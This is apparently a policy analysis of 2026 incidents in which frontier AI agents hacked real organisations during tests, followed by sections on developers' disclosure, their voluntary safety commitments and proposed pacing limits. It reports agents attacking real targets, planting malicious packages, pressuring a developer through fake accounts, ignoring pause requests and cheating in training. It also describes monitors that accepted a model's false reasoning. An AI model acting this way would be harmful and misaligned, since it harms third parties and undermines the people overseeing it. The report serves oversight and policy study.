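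In each case Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public repository, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

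In July Anthropic called this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had received false information and appeared to believe it. By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but kept attacking at about the same rate, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The research model's decision to stop had looked encouraging in July, but it turned out to be partly luck, because the model kept going in most reruns.

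On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported a separate incident from its testing of Mythos 5. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

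CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in by one of its models during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. These reports brought the number of leading developers with this kind of failure to four, so it is hard to blame the failures on one careless laboratory.

### Who told the public, and whether they had to

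| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When the developer went public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 10–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 19 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | Anthropic, August | 9 September |

Both companies were slow to find the incidents but published quickly once their leaders understood what they had found. OpenAI went public about eight weeks after its staff first saw forbidden internet access, and Anthropic took at least six months to notice its earliest case. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment that METR ran from mid-February to mid-March of misalignment risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's January break-in had already happened when the assessment began, but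 nobody knew about it.

No federal law on AI obliged any of the four companies to tell the public, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited a legal duty in its first statement. California's 2025 act requires developers to report certain critical incidents to a state office rather than the public. The state has since sued over the Hugging Face incident. Two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news analysis of the breach, the bill would require reports only for a short list of severe events, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage, that occur outside structured testing. The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins all took place during structured testing, so the bill probably would not have required reports on them.

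Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of good faith than OpenAI's. Hugging Face had already publicised its break-in and gone to law enforcement, so staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI. The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed nothing, and the company could very likely have kept quiet. It told them within four days of starting its review and told the public three days later. This was a success for voluntary conduct, and one company's disclosure led directly to another's. But outsiders only know about the incidents that a developer looked for, found and chose to publish.

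Developers also get to interpret their own accidents. A critic quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* complained that Anthropic had written to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and had later walked the letter back. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but for some weeks legislators had only the explanation more favorable to the company.

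### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On 14 August, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of its own models covering the period to 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic argues that its models probably cannot do much in secret, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. If some misalignment exists anyway, it expects that monitoring and other controls will probably limit the harm. Anthropic lists ways this could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

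METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

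The reason for the verdict matters more than the verdict itself. If a model is safe because it has good aims, its developer has some grounds to hope it will stay safe as it improves, but if it is safe because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, every more capable successor needs a new safety argument. METR's agreement is therefore evidence that the systems of July 2026 were not an existential danger, but it is little evidence that later systems could not be.

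This was a light review. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its next assessment, part of a move towards evaluators working inside companies. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk low, but found it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. The extra access did not give the public more to read. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

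### How far the incidents support the existential argument

The incidents strongly support one premise, that a system's aims may differ from what its makers intended. OpenAI found that complicated cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model. Training had rewarded some of the conduct the company wanted to prevent.

Support for instrumental convergence is weaker but not negligible. The agents gathered credentials, computing resources and access because these were useful for a test, much as the argument predicts, and some kept gathering them after losing sight of their own tasks. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in an essay marking a year since the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe the groups of agents as secret "civilizations" that chose leaders and investigated their own mortality. The rest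 of the record makes the agents seem less purposeful. They blocked one another's work, ignored requests to pause and spent days on a check that did not exist. Nothing OpenAI published shows an aim that outlasted the tests or an attempt to gain power over people. In its own four cases, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no effort to evade oversight.

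The incidents do not directly support the claim that people could not recover from a failure. Hugging Face used its own AI tools to detect and contain the intrusion before it knew where the attack came from. OpenAI shut down the runs and locked away the research model. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argues that the OpenAI case is mostly about containment and that long-established security practices still determine the outcome. That seems right for the harm that occurred. The argument is less reassuring about the future, because OpenAI's sandbox was built on those practices and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws.

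Carlsmith's table gives a rough idea of how much the incidents could change an estimate of existential risk. He put 40% on the step that making AI safe is much harder than making it attractive to deploy. A reader who now says 60% would raise the total by half, from about 5% to about 8%. The incidents provide little evidence about his later step, that power-seeking systems would permanently disempower nearly everyone, so a sceptic who gave that step 1% in June had little reason to revise it in September.

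The incidents also bear on the case for resilience. Smaller failures did come first, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and the companies responded. OpenAI paused part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold. But OpenAI understood a warning that its own staff had seen in May only after a break-in at another company.

### Evidence that would change the picture

The most alarming discovery would be a model that protects itself or its access when no task rewards it for doing so, for example by copying itself elsewhere after its test has ended. Similar break-ins with the normal safeguards on would also matter a great deal, because the best excuse for what happened in July is that those safeguards were off. So would an incident in which a developer knew what was happening and still could not stop it.

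Newer models that reliably stop when they lack permission, in situations they cannot distinguish from real ones, would be evidence in the other direction. Anthropic has some evidence of this kind. When it recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The improvement is large, but 30% is not a safe rate for systems that run in great numbers. Across ten independent runs of the same situation, the chance of at least one harmful action would be 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' better behavior. An experiment that separated these explanations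 would be more informative than another good test score.

Monitoring needs the same kind of proof. Anthropic says its live blocking monitors catch this behaviour reliably, but one of its newer monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was fake. Outside testers could plant violations in several companies' systems and publish how many the monitors caught. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled method exists for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may just teach models to do well on alignment tests. Until such a method exists, an auditor can confirm that a company ran the checks it promised without learning whether the model is safe.

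## What companies promised in 2023 and 2024, and what they did

Leading AI developers made one set of promises to the White House in July 2023 and another to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Enough time has passed to check whether the companies kept these promises, but neither set made anyone responsible for checking.

### The White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming), with particular attention to biological and chemical weapons, hacking and models' ability to copy themselves.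 They promised to work towards sharing information about dangers with one another and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model. They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported faults, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on each significant new model. The last two commitments were to prioritise research on social risks such as bias, and to build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change, which the companies also had commercial reasons to do.

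The list had no deadlines. Companies would start immediately and continue until regulations on the same issues took effect, and the White House described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already on the market. They would never have required a public report from a company whose models were always slightly less powerful than the leader's. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

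### The Seoul commitments

All seven of the first White House signatories also signed in Seoul. Cohere, IBM and xAI joined them, along with Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is much more demanding than the White House list. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The most important promise for existential risk was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not stay below those thresholds.

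The companies would set the thresholds themselves, with input from their governments "as appropriate". They could withhold information that was dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish, and they had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing them. A company that broke its word risked only embarrassment. There was already some reason to doubt that companies would keep such promises. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in 2023, four developers had agreed to let government testers examine models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to provide that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

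### How the White House signatories scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society, 2025). They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with wording taken from the original text. The commitment on social risks, for example, became four questions, including whether the company protects children and whether it empowers its trust and safety teams. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole group settled the rest. The group attributed much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the commitments. If two careful researchers with the same instructions disagreed this often, companies could easily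 disagree too about what they had promised.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 indicators (83.3%), and Apple, which had signed a year later than most, scored lowest, with 4 (13.3%). The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the September group. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's existing business better. The high scores are therefore less impressive, because a company can score well by promising what it already planned to do. For instance, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models.

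Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Rewarding outsiders for reporting faults had the second-lowest average, 34.4%, with eight companies scoring zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two had red-teamed for every danger on the list. Labelling AI-generated content had the highest average, 92.2%, partly because several companies made no sound or images to label. The eight companies that did averaged 83.9%.

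These scores measure only what companies disclose publicly. A company might protect its model weights very well and say nothing about it because the details would help attackers. Some of the companies that scored zero on security do very little model development. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta earned its point on protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

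The 53.3% is therefore an estimate of how much an outsider could confirm, and companies may have kept a larger share of their promises. But in a race between developers, a promise reassures a rival only if the rival can confirm that it was kept.

### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul promise is easier to check because it had a deadline and required a document. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI signed on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. That brought the number of signatories to 20. About a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed what each company had produced.

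| Position in March 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Draft only | xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

xAI released its final version in August 2025, six months late. The six companies in the last row had still published nothing when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the field that December. In July 2026 Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

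Publishing a document did not necessarily fulfil the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that campaigns for responsible AI development, judged that ten of the original 16 signatories had missed at least one part of the promise by the deadline, including Meta, despite its having a framework. It gave its best grade, a B-, to Anthropic and an F to six companies.

The most important promise was to halt development or deployment under certain conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 published frameworks. Nine had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So ten months after the deadline, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had published all three elements.

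Even those rules were loose. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the risk-management group SaferAI, scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company scored above 50% on the commitment to halt development. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Meta would stop only if its model "uniquely" made a catastrophe possible, so it could continue if a rival's model was equally dangerous.

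No company had set a limit that combined the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not specify what chance of such harm it would accept. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the company's limit is close to the one society would choose. Safeguards against loss of control scored lowest of those in the frameworks, with a median of 6%. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptable-risk criteria for its misalignment thresholds because it regarded them as exploratory.

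The standard is harsh, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. The scores also cover only documents, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore have avoided much of the shortfall by using methods already in their peers' frameworks.

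### Late and missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers describe how they built and tested a model. It published a six-page card about three weeks later. Fortune (2025) judged that the model was almost certainly covered by the promise to publish reports that companies had made to the White House. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments, as Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). They also complained that Google would not confirm whether government testers had examined the model. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5.

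Google can reasonably argue that it kept to the wording of its commitments, since neither set specified when a report had to appear and Google had called the early release a preview. The lawmakers more or less conceded this gap when they asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. The delay still defeated much of the purpose of reporting, because a safety report published three weeks after a release gives nobody outside the company a chance to object beforehand.

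In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without publishing a technical safety report. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since its own o3 and o4-mini did better on many tests. OpenAI was probably right under the White House definition, but that definition was flawed because it let a company release a very capable model without a report as long as a better model existed.

xAI has less of an excuse. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results, according to Stelling and colleagues. Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework. When the final version came out the following month, those thresholds had gone.

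### The ratings of 2026

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. On existential safety, the weakest of the six areas, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

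The institute has taken a side in this debate. It published the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, and designed the index to put pressure on companies' reputations. At least one panellist, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that advocates regulation. The individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell how far the experts disagreed. The two scorings by academics and SaferAI are useful comparisons because they used different methods.

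| Company | White House promises, public evidence to end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |

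All three assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at the top, so it is unlikely that the institute's politics produced its ranking. They differ on Meta and Google DeepMind, mainly because Meta's framework had firmer wording while Google DeepMind did better on broader measures such as research. The absolute grades are less reliable than the order because each depends on how much the graders thought a company should be doing.

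The differences between companies are a more serious problem for voluntary promises than the low average. One careless rival can undo the others' caution, and promises seem to have had the least effect on the companies that were already least careful. Some of those companies are behind in capability, which makes the gap in caution less dangerous while they remain behind.

### What the promises achieved

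The best argument for the promises is that they spread a common practice fast. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. Eighteen months later there were a dozen, most of which covered testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights, and conditions for stopping. Few laws go from an idea to normal industry practice that quickly. Voluntary frameworks also suit a young science, because a company can try a method and replace it if it fails.

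The frameworks then gave legislators something to work from, where in early 2023 they would have had very little. METR compares passages from California's 2025 act and the European Union's code of practice with the companies' own documents. The act and the code both require developers to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, as the companies had already begun to do. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments at the time but said that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", as Tech Monitor reported.

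Supporters can also point out that the Seoul commitments gained signatures across borders that national laws struggle to cross, but follow-through across those borders was much weaker. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed.

It is also hard to know how much the promises changed companies' behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested their models for dangerous capabilities anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently after signing, because nobody can work this out from the existing record. The argument about later laws is sounder, since it holds even if the promises changed no company's behaviour at the time. But a law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks will be only as strict as those frameworks.

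### Vague wording and weak will

Better drafting would have settled some of these disputes. A rule requiring a safety report on the day of release, with a definition of release, would have made clear whether Google was in breach. A capability test, instead of a comparison with the best existing model, would have decided whether OpenAI owed a report on GPT-4.1. Wang and colleagues similarly want commitments to specify what counts as evidence that a company has met them. Vague wording also hurts careful companies, which cannot prove that they have done enough.

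Mistral did not publish its promised framework, and xAI released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised. Clearer drafting would not have helped, because both promises were already clear. Both companies could train such models, so they could easily afford to write the documents. They faced little consequence for failing to do so. A regulator with the power to fine them or delay a release might have made them comply, and so might a large customer that insisted on seeing the document.

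The companies could also change their own limits. The AGORA text of the Seoul commitments allows signatories to change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain the change and their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that seemed to weaken commitments without a clear justification, which does not meet that condition. A company that does give its reasons can raise its own threshold and release the model without breaking the commitments.

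## Limits that AI companies set for themselves

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, was the first of the AI companies' safety frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's strictest promise and explained why.

### From an unconditional stop to a conditional one

The original policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More dangerous models needed tighter security and stronger safeguards against misuse. If Anthropic's models outgrew its precautions, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" until the precautions caught up. The promise applied even if a rival was less careful, although Anthropic reserved an exception for extreme emergencies. One aim was to give policymakers a template, according to tianpan.co's *Measuring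 Agent Capabilities and Anthropic’s RSP* (2025), a set of personal notes on the company.

Anthropic loosened the rule in stages. The October 2024 version let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that model's safety level so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The February 2026 version dropped the general promise to stop. Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports, one of which METR reviewed in October.

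Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors continued. The company argues that if careful developers stop, they can no longer study the most advanced models, and the least careful developers set the pace. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic says it expects that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier did the same "in a verifiable manner".

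Chris Painter, METR's policy director, worried in the same Time article that danger could now rise gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and it promised to stop anyway. A limit that gives way under competition fails when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic's account of the incentives is still right, and it is much the same as the case for binding rules. If every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, all would be willing to stop, but none would have to go first.

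### The pauses of 2026

Companies held back in 2026, even though this put them at some disadvantage. After the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause training, Altman said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same month, staff at several companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, Fortune (2026) reported.

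Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is probably the best example of a self-imposed limit that worked, because OpenAI gave up a planned product over its own test results. OpenAI also had some commercial reason to do so, since customers have little use for an agent that deceives them. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

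Anthropic's restraint came earlier, before training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had argued in September that the industry must slow down. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he thought researchers could use the extra time well. He was also newly worried that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and that a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

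In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The company wanted to better secure its model weights and improve alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

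Amodei thinks responsible practices spread from one AI company to others. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few of these messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and it plausibly explains how safety frameworks spread so quickly after 2023. It works best for practices that are a small burden compared with losing a good researcher, which a long delay is not.

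Defenders of voluntary limits can fairly say that both companies acted on their own standards, and that a regulator might have taken months to reach the same decision. Yet Amodei evidently does not think that pauses like his own are enough, because he used the essay announcing the delay to outline legislation. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside every frontier developer, and he wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training runs.

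### Why six weeks buy only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The figure is so small because Anthropic postponed only one training run and is continuing its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving algorithms, running smaller experiments and preparing data, and the January run will benefit from what they find. They also have strong models to help them. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November one clearly outperforms its best public model, Fable 5.2.

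A simplified calculation gives a similar figure. If the postponed model would make research 6% faster than Anthropic's best existing model does, then working without it for 42 days loses 42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days of progress. The company would lose close to six weeks only if it stopped research as well as training.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei suggests that a law could start with 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran both versions through the AI Futures Project's model. Their results, together with Lifland's figures, suggest that a short recurring wait has more effect than a longer one-time delay.

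| Wait after every new model | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Amodei had hoped in September that pacing would buy "an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not. Their estimate and Lifland's come from the same quite speculative model of how AI speeds up AI research, so one does not independently support the other. Lifland's group also strongly favors having companies pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

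The 2 to 3 days also measure how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, not whether the delay achieved the purpose Anthropic gave for it. If thieves would have stolen the next model in December and better security stops them in January, the delay was worthwhile even though dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. Outsiders can't judge that without knowing what the company fixed during the six weeks.

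### A limit based on perplexity

None of these pauses came with a number that rivals could adopt. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The measure he favours comes from pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word).

Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it did not see in training. If it gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, is the average of these losses over the test text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Lower scores are better, but no model can reach zero because text is never completely predictable.

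overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The middle column below converts them into the probability that a model typically gives the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as developers usually do.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
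| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative capabilities, still unknown |

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so developers can use perplexity to anticipate them even when nobody knows what to test for. Perplexity also remains useful regardless of how much of the development AI does by itself. He expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well as models improve, and models to recognise more often when they are being tested. He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs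 of misbehaviour.

OpenAI's promise is a better kind than most in the 2025 frameworks because it ties a number to a condition for going further. But Pachocki named neither the first limit nor the exact milestone. When critics raised problems, several OpenAI employees replied that this was not yet a specific proposal (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The promise also puts OpenAI at a disadvantage, since the published values give competitors a clearer view of its progress.

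The published curve also shows that perplexity misses much of the progress in AI models. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's scores barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more useful. Most of that progress came from later stages of training. The scores then improved sharply during 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on.

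### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but thought perplexity alone was a poor basis for a limit.

The companies' scores are hard to compare, partly because they are on different scales. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, the one that splits it into 100 tokens scores 1.0 per token and the one that splits it into 125 scores 0.8. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Davidmanheim warns that a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit than they are. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies also test on different texts. OpenAI uses its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will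 KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and it can hardly share that with rivals. Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only how steeply each curve falls.

Kaplan's larger objection is that perplexity does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for completing tasks well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists Kaplan's examples with their scores on an index of overall capability.

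| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If OpenAI had promised never to train a model with a loss below 0.90, it could not have built GPT-4.5, but it could still have built o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their capability index rose from 130 to 140.

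A cap that kept developers from improving pretraining would also lead them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could be more dangerous. The cheating that OpenAI's models learned in training before the Hugging Face break-in lends his warning some support.

Developers could also manipulate the perplexity score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, remark that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text worse and so appear further from the limit, while losing almost nothing that customers or researchers care about. Larsen et al. still consider perplexity harder to manipulate than a company's written argument that its model is safe. They conclude that a cap would be good but weaker than other proposals, such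 as a limit on how much computing power goes into AI research. Under a cap on models alone, research would continue, and progress could jump when the cap was lifted or broken.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki acknowledged that his proposal makes it difficult to compare laboratories and neglects later training, and he always meant to combine perplexity with other measurements. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan's objections are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but they do not include an alternative limit.

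### What would make a pact hold

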